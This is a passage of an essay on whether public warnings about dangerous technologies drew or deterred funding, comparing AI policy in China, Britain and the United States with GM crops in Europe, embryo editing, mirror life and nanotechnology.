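On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Western accounts usually trace the plan to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, or to the reports on AI that the Obama White House published later that year.

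Neither AlphaGo nor the White House reports were much of a warning. AlphaGo was a demonstration, and the reports mostly recommended research and training. They discussed risks such as job losses, but the first concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

The argument that the White House reports prompted China's AI plan relies on similarities between the documents. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) finds the same recommendations in both countries' documents, including long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, training for talented people and work on AI's risks, and some of the policy details also match. A New York Times article of February 2018, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, quotes an expert who thought the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for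 China's. The expert was right to hedge, because any government that asked experts how to promote AI would have received a similar list. Chinese officials may well have used the reports as a template, but that doesn't mean the reports made them want a plan.

Two professors who had advised the Chinese government said AlphaGo's matches galvanised politicians, according to CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017). Accounts differ about which match mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Lee Sedol's defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, gives that role to AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, in a book excerpt published by the Asia Society. That match probably didn't prompt the plan itself, which appeared less than two months later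 and must have taken longer to draft. The Sputnik comparison is also useful to people seeking money, and the Council on Foreign Relations used it to argue for a surge of American funding in response.

Interest in AI was growing in China before either match. The State Council listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that Chinese technology companies were investing heavily well before the government set targets.

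Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, explain it in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* without mentioning AlphaGo or the White House. They place it in a long tradition of using science to raise productivity. They think the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, pushed for the plan partly to stay relevant. Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot" and compares it to a wish list for Santa. Chinese leaders also hoped that AI would help with the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city traffic and the conduct of civil servants. Military uses were one goal among many.

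They wrote within two weeks of the plan's publication, so they may have missed something that happened in private. But their account makes it unlikely that one Go match produced the policy. AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority and may have brought the plan forward. If so, it was a signal of feasibility rather than a warning, like Joliot's 1939 paper on neutrons. People who worried about AI would then have contributed slightly and indirectly to China's plan, because they had helped to fund the company that built AlphaGo.

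The plan also called for laws, ethical rules and supervision to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Creemers and colleagues considered this unusually foresighted.

### Britain's safety institute and its supercomputers

Britain is a much clearer case of a government responding to warnings. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement appeared, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to discuss the risks of AI. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

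At the summit Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute began as a taskforce, for which the government had announced £100 million in April. The taskforce was supposed to help Britain build and adopt its own large models, as well as make them safe, but by the time it became the institute, it worked almost entirely on safety. In this case the warnings seem to have shifted money from building AI to testing it.

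Spending on computers was much larger.

| Date | Safety institute | Public computing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | about £900 million for a national supercomputer and an AI Research Resource |
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute | |
| November 2023 | Institute launched | AI Research Resource raised from £100 million to £300 million, then another £500 million promised |
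| August 2024 | | New government shelves £1.3 billion of these plans |
| June 2025 | Budget of about £66 million a year | up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh; £1 billion to expand AI computing |

The first promise came a week before the pause letter, so the letter can't explain it. Ministers did draw on the warnings to justify the November increase, which they announced at the summit partly as a way to let researchers test advanced models for safety. But they also promised it would lead to new drugs and clean energy, and they might have found the money without the summit.

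The £1.75 billion the government promised for computing in June 2025 would fund the institute for about 26 years. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because supercomputers are expensive, serve scientists in many fields and are also available to the institute. Still, the Labour government had inherited both commitments, and it cut the computing budget in 2024 when it was short of money. It restored most of that budget within a year because it wanted economic growth, a motive that did not depend on fear of AI.

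### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety near the top of the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. France named the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. On the eve of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

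India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a $200 billion boost to investment. India's technology ministry said 92 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and 13 developers of advanced models made voluntary commitments, according to Asianet Newsable. One commitment was to gather evidence about how people use AI (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called for collective ways to reduce the risks, but Brookings (2026) concludes that the summit's main theme shifted from safety to the spread and adoption of AI. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the declaration in New Delhi.

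The warnings of 2023 had therefore created a regular meeting of national leaders and AI executives, which later hosts used to attract investment. The warnings helped the AI industry in this way, though nobody seems to have intended it. The meetings probably did not add much investment. Companies like to save large announcements for events that national leaders attend, and many of the data centres they promised in Paris and New Delhi would have gone ahead anyway.

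### "The Project"

American officials also focused on safety first. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

By then a different argument was circulating in Washington, from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The essay was partly addressed to officials, and it also helped him raise money for a hedge fund. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power.

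He based his argument on the dangers of leaving superintelligence to private companies. Chinese spies could steal a superintelligent system from a start-up, because no private company can defend itself against a determined state. Whoever commanded such a system would hold the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thought it mad to give that to a chief executive. Competing companies would also neglect safety. A government with a secure lead over China could use some of that lead to slow down at the critical moment and check that it could control what it had built. He thought regulation would be too slow when the situation might change every week.

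Altman's 2015 email to Musk had used the danger of AI to argue for a new laboratory, and Aschenbrenner used it similarly to argue for government control. Many AI safety researchers regarded his essays as a betrayal, because he had come from their circles and turned arguments for caution into a case for speed. That criticism is a little unfair to the chapter, which gives safety as one of the main reasons for government control. He also admitted that he was not confident a government would handle the dangers well.

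Fortune (2025) reports that policymakers and people in national security passed Aschenbrenner's essays around, and that Trump's daughter Ivanka praised them online. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought when he read them that some general would say, "This requires action." Officials who say they acted because of the essays are harder to find.

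The best candidate is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. On 19 November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would give the project first claim on scarce supplies. It does not specify how much funding Congress should provide.

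Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report of almost 800 pages offered no evidence for this and mentioned AGI only where it recommended building it. During the Second World War, by contrast, Vannevar Bush had reason to think that German physicists were working on a bomb.

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he wanted the United States to assume China might surprise it at any time. Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that there were risks people would have to confront. This hardly answers the question, since neither government would control AGI if people had lost control of it.

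Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in the interview. The timing and the resemblance suggest that the essays had some influence, but many people in Washington already wanted to outcompete China, and the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison. The two proposals appear together in the notes to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work. The study warns that data centres built from existing supplies could contain Chinese components designed for sabotage.

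### What the United States actually funded

In 2025, Congress used that year's defence bill to tell the Pentagon to form a committee to study the path to AGI. It did not create the commission's programme, which would have cost much more.

The project that most resembled Aschenbrenner's prediction was Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced it in January 2025. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares it with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, each of which cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. That share would now be about $100 billion a year, roughly what Stargate's backers promised. But Stargate's investors expected to make money, and the government did not take control.

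Direct federal spending was much smaller. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and government data, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In December the Energy Department announced the mission's first funding, about $320 million. Together these sums come to up to about $1.1 billion, or roughly 1% of what a project on the old scale would cost each year. This total excludes classified work and the military's much larger spending on drones and other autonomous systems, so actual federal spending is higher.

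Some official documents do cite risk as a reason to build. A week before leaving office, Biden offered federal land for AI data centres, partly on the grounds that building them at home would help keep powerful future systems away from adversaries. In an AI strategy published in January 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its staff to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intended. The department was evidently aware of the warning about alignment but more worried about China.

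Some documents do cite danger as a reason to build AI, but the danger is nearly always what a rival might do with it. The fear that nobody could control AI appears mostly as an objection the writer has to answer.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Warnings can also lead rivals to cooperate. Three days before the commission published its report in 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went somewhat further in 2026.

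Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, though the summit produced no major breakthrough (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term and almost the same word Bostrom had used in 2014 to name a danger.

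At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi and Trump agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). They still disagreed about what governments should do. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

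The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one place and only major operations in another. The narrower version would leave a great deal to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

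The race continued during the talks. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on weapons. There may not be one, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while building them.

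It is not clear how much the warnings contributed to the talks. The official subject was the risks of AI, and scientists had spent years persuading governments that those risks were real. But by 2026 AI companies were themselves disclosing alarming incidents, and officials had seen what the models could do to computer networks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

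### Does calling AI a decisive weapon invite a race?

Critics of "Situational Awareness" argue that it helps bring about the race it describes. If American officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, they will try to be first, and Chinese officials will notice and have little choice but to try as well. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them.

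The political scientist Nathan Sears made a more general version of this argument in 2023. He found that governments in the twentieth century repeatedly failed to remove threats to humanity because they came to see them as threats to the nation. Seeing a threat this way leads governments to build weapons rather than cooperate. This can happen even when the fear is mistaken. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own before discovering that the Soviets had only four.

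Aschenbrenner answers that he was making a prediction, and he called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expected governments to take over AI development once it became powerful enough, regardless of what anyone wrote. China's plan partly supports him. It proposed using AI in military command and defence equipment seven years before his essays, and armies can see the value of better drones without reading such essays.

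But that is a weaker claim than the one the critics are attacking. The Chinese plan treated AI as a useful technology for many purposes, and its target of 1 trillion yuan suggests an ordinary growing industry. The plan contains nothing about a single system that would decide the balance of power. "Situational Awareness" and the commission spread the belief that a government must do whatever it takes to reach AGI first, but a government can see the military value of AI without concluding that.

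Aschenbrenner also expected officials to act mainly because of what AI could do. He forecast that frightening demonstrations, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons, would be decisive. He noted that American officials had done little about the atomic bomb until the evidence improved. If he is right, his essays had little effect on when governments would act. They could still affect what governments did, because an official alarmed by a demonstration will turn to whatever plan is available.

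So the content of the warning matters a great deal. In Grace's game, a player who expects the weapon to destroy everyone has no reason to build it, even if the other player does. An official who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence is in roughly that position, but one who believes only that it would be decisive has a strong reason to hurry. Kuiken had heard both claims and based his policy on the second.

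## Technologies whose funding fell or stalled after warnings

Activity in genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, the editing of human embryos, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) fell or stayed very small after public warnings. The warnings could still have attracted a few people while driving away many more, but evidently warnings do not always attract more money than they drive away. By contrast, funding for nanotechnology grew quickly even though its best-known promoter had also warned about it.

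### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Plant scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by adding genes for traits such as resistance to insects. British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996. In March that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after ministers had long said that beef was safe. When Greenpeace and other campaigners warned that GM crops might harm health or the environment, many Europeans had little faith in official reassurance. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. Other scientists strongly criticised his experiment, but it greatly increased public alarm.

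That October the European Union approved a GM crop for planting, the last before a pause of several years. In June 1999 several environment ministers agreed to block new approvals until the EU had stricter laws, and this unofficial moratorium lasted until 2004. It blocked the sale of new GM crops but not field trials. Even so, notifications of field trials fell 79%, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002 (European Commission, *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide*, 2008). *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the drop mainly to the moratorium, and also mentions the public's dislike of GM food. A GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and field trials are an expensive part of that. Few companies will pay for them if they don't expect permission to sell the crop.

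The timing suggests that the rule reduced trials more than the warnings did. Researchers still notified governments of about 250 trials in 1998, about two years after the campaigns began, and the number fell steeply after the ministers acted. Companies plan trials in advance, so part of the fall may have been a delayed response to the campaigns. But bitcoin's price also reacted much more to binding rules than to general warnings. Without the campaigns, though, the ministers would have had much less reason to act.

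The United States can serve as a rough control group for Europe, a comparison that most of the other technologies lack. American notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002, the year European ones reached their lowest point. The two counts are not directly comparable, because American researchers had to submit a notification every year, while a European one covered 2.6 years on average. Even with the European figure multiplied by 2.6, the United States had almost eight times as many. Farmers worldwide planted 58.7 million hectares of GM crops that year, while Spain, the main European grower, had about 25,000. American notifications fell to 867 by 2007 even without a moratorium, so some of Europe's decline might have happened anyway.

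Some of the research probably moved abroad. Klaus Menrad warned that the longer the moratorium lasted, the more likely biotechnology companies would be to leave (Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*). The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Notification of field trials with GM plants in Belgium* records that several companies closed research centres there. It adds that the Belgian industry halted its field trials in late 2002 to pressure the government, so part of the fall was a protest. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. To the extent that companies moved trials to America, the comparison exaggerates how much research Europe's alarm prevented.

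European notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, about 30 of them in countries that had joined the EU since 2004. Large companies, which many campaigners distrusted most, submitted about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from research institutes fell sharply. The Commission's review suggests that smaller organisations lacked the resources to handle the paperwork or absorb the loss of trials to vandals. The alarm therefore left large companies more dominant in the field.

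### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this realistic in the 2010s. In December 2015 an international summit led by David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, called for restraint. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) notes that the academies behind the summit had no regulatory power, but describes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' participation as a coup, because Chinese scientists had seemed to be racing ahead. In the same month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

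The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the summit's advice and in November 2018 announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing (Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019)). A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. As of spring 2026, the only known gene-edited people were the twins and a third child from the same experiment, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

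Investors kept funding CRISPR after the 2015 summit. In 2016, Editas, Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics, which planned to treat patients with gene editing, raised about $250 million in total by selling shares to the public. Such treatments affect only the patient, so they mostly avoided the controversy over editing babies. By comparison, the largest known investment in heritable editing is $30 million, which a company called Preventive announced in autumn 2025 (Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025)). Preventive's backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

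Two other start-ups soon failed. Bootstrap Bio, announced in 2024, stopped work in late 2025. "We ran out of money," its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED. He said he could not interest enough investors despite some promising laboratory results. Cathy Tie launched a company in August 2025 that she deliberately named Manhattan Project, telling NPR (2025) that ending genetic disease was as significant a mission as the original. The company, also called Manhattan Genomics, operated for about four months before its founders fell out, and Tie says she returned the investors' money. In March 2026 she started another, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that it was testing its technology on cells in New York that September.

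The warnings probably did not attract these companies. Bootstrap already existed when three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025)). The organisations repeated their call that November because of news about commercial plans (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)), so by then investment was prompting warnings. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might change the rules because it dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment. That prospect is a more obvious reason to start such a company in 2025.

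The warnings alone do not explain the low funding. Since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos, mainly because of the politics of abortion. Laboratory research still continues. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes new experiments on single-cell embryos. Researchers have been most restrained about starting pregnancies with edited embryos, where the law is clearest.

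### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and spread out of control. Nobody can make these bacteria yet. The researchers recommended that nobody be allowed to try, and that funders "make clear that they will not support such work" (GMWatch).

Several American funders agreed, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which adds that some of the researchers had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and a ban on that would require further action by Congress or regulators. Ireland (2026) reported that month, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad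 idea'*, that no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism.

Funding for mirror life research was small even before the warning. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, a news summary, mentions two related grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total. Ireland says that the EU and China had also funded mirror life projects, and that some of the funding was as recent as 2019. If no large grants followed before the warning appeared in December 2024, the field was already receiving little new money. The warning may have prevented future funding more than it cut existing funding.

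Warnings about mirror life attracted effort mostly from people who want to prevent it. Scientists set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to study the risks, and the fund asked the National Academies to hold a workshop. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. By November 2026, researchers were also working on ways to detect mirror organisms (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

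There is no public sign that anyone began working on mirror life because of the warning, but this is limited evidence because anyone who wanted it as a weapon would hide the work. The public learned what had drawn al-Qaeda to biological weapons only because a reporter happened to buy a computer containing the evidence more than two years later. Two years since the warning is also a short time for a technology that experts think is 10 to 30 years away.

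Scientists also disagree about whether to act while mirror life is still so far off. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, as saying that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on the basic research. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers doubt it is wise to raise an alarm so far in advance. But an early alarm has the advantage that hardly anyone has to give up a career or a product to heed it.

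### Nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, in which he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, atom by atom. He expected them to bring cheap goods and cures for disease. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Both predictions rested on the same claim about what the machines could do. The book made the word "nanotechnology" famous.

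In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that people should give up some research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics because self-replicating products would be too dangerous. American federal spending on nanotechnology then rose from about $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001 and about $1.2 billion in 2005.

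President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, about two months before Joy's essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt it. Drexler's book had appeared 14 years earlier, and since then scientists had learned to move single atoms and had discovered carbon nanotubes, which gave officials better reasons to spend money. Drexler may still have helped by getting politicians excited about the subject. In 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was vice president when the initiative began.

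The leaders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative wanted the public to be excited about nanotechnology but not afraid of it. They mostly funded new materials, electronics and instruments, and avoided Eric Drexler's self-copying machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative, argued that such machines were impossible, and in 2003 accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". That December, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had included a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but the final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, a more conventional subject.

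The benefits Drexler promised may therefore have attracted money to the field, but his warning almost certainly did not. Officials saw the warning as a threat to their budget and responded by denying that the dangerous machines could work. Drexler's own research programme received hardly any of the money. The case shows that a field can accept promising claims about what is possible and reject frightening ones, at least when the two depend on different machines. AI companies would find this harder, because the abilities that make a model valuable are largely the ones people fear.

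### Why some technologies were easier to hold back

Embryo editing and mirror life offered investors nothing they could legally or practically sell soon. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* says that more than 70 countries have outlawed heritable editing. By contrast, Genentech made insulin within two and a half years of its founding, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 a month after introducing it. But a quick profit does not always protect a technology from warnings. American farmers were already buying GM seed when Europe turned against it. European ministers could remove the profit because companies need approval to sell a new GM crop, whereas OpenAI needed no approval to release ChatGPT.

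Governments also did not fear falling behind a military rival in these technologies. Better maize offered little military advantage, and mirror bacteria would threaten whoever released them along with everyone else. Governments had more reason to compete over embryo editing, but China imprisoned the scientist who pioneered it. Some founders do appeal to national rivalry. Eriona Hysolli, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, told WIRED that the United States should lead the field. So far this argument has persuaded a few investors but not the government.

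Public funders had the most influence over mirror life, where a few refusals could block much of the available funding. They had less over GM crops, because large companies submitted about 65% of European trial notifications between 1991 and 2001. But dependence on public money does not always make a field cautious. American nanotechnology relied heavily on federal grants and grew because officials wanted it to. The US government was the only funder of the American atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt approved the project.

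A small research community can agree on a halt more easily than a large one. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the research that worried the scientists at Asilomar (Cernea Clark 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Paul Berg later attributed the meeting's success partly to its being held before opposition had hardened, and thought economic interests would make a similar meeting much less likely to succeed. Mirror life research now looks much like recombinant DNA research did then, but with less money to be made. CRISPR, by contrast, is cheap and widely available, so one determined scientist could break the consensus on embryo editing. But even a small community can agree to continue, and most of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to resume their research.

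People also lost little by giving up these technologies, because they had alternatives. European farmers could keep planting ordinary seed. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, without editing any. Chemists can develop drugs from mirror-image molecules without making a mirror organism. Roosevelt had no comparable substitute for an atomic bomb if Germany was about to build one, and a company that thinks AI will soon do most office work has no obvious substitute for AI.

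Events and public taste make it hard to say how much of the restraint came from warnings. He Jiankui's experiment shocked people who had paid no attention to the 2015 summit, and before most Europeans had heard of GM crops, infected beef had damaged their trust in food regulators. Lheureux and Menrad also cite a 2002 survey which found that Europeans widely rejected biotechnology in plants but strongly supported its medical uses. Both uses rely on genetic engineering and had attracted warnings, but a diabetic has a much better reason to accept insulin from engineered bacteria than a shopper has to accept slightly cheaper tomato purée.
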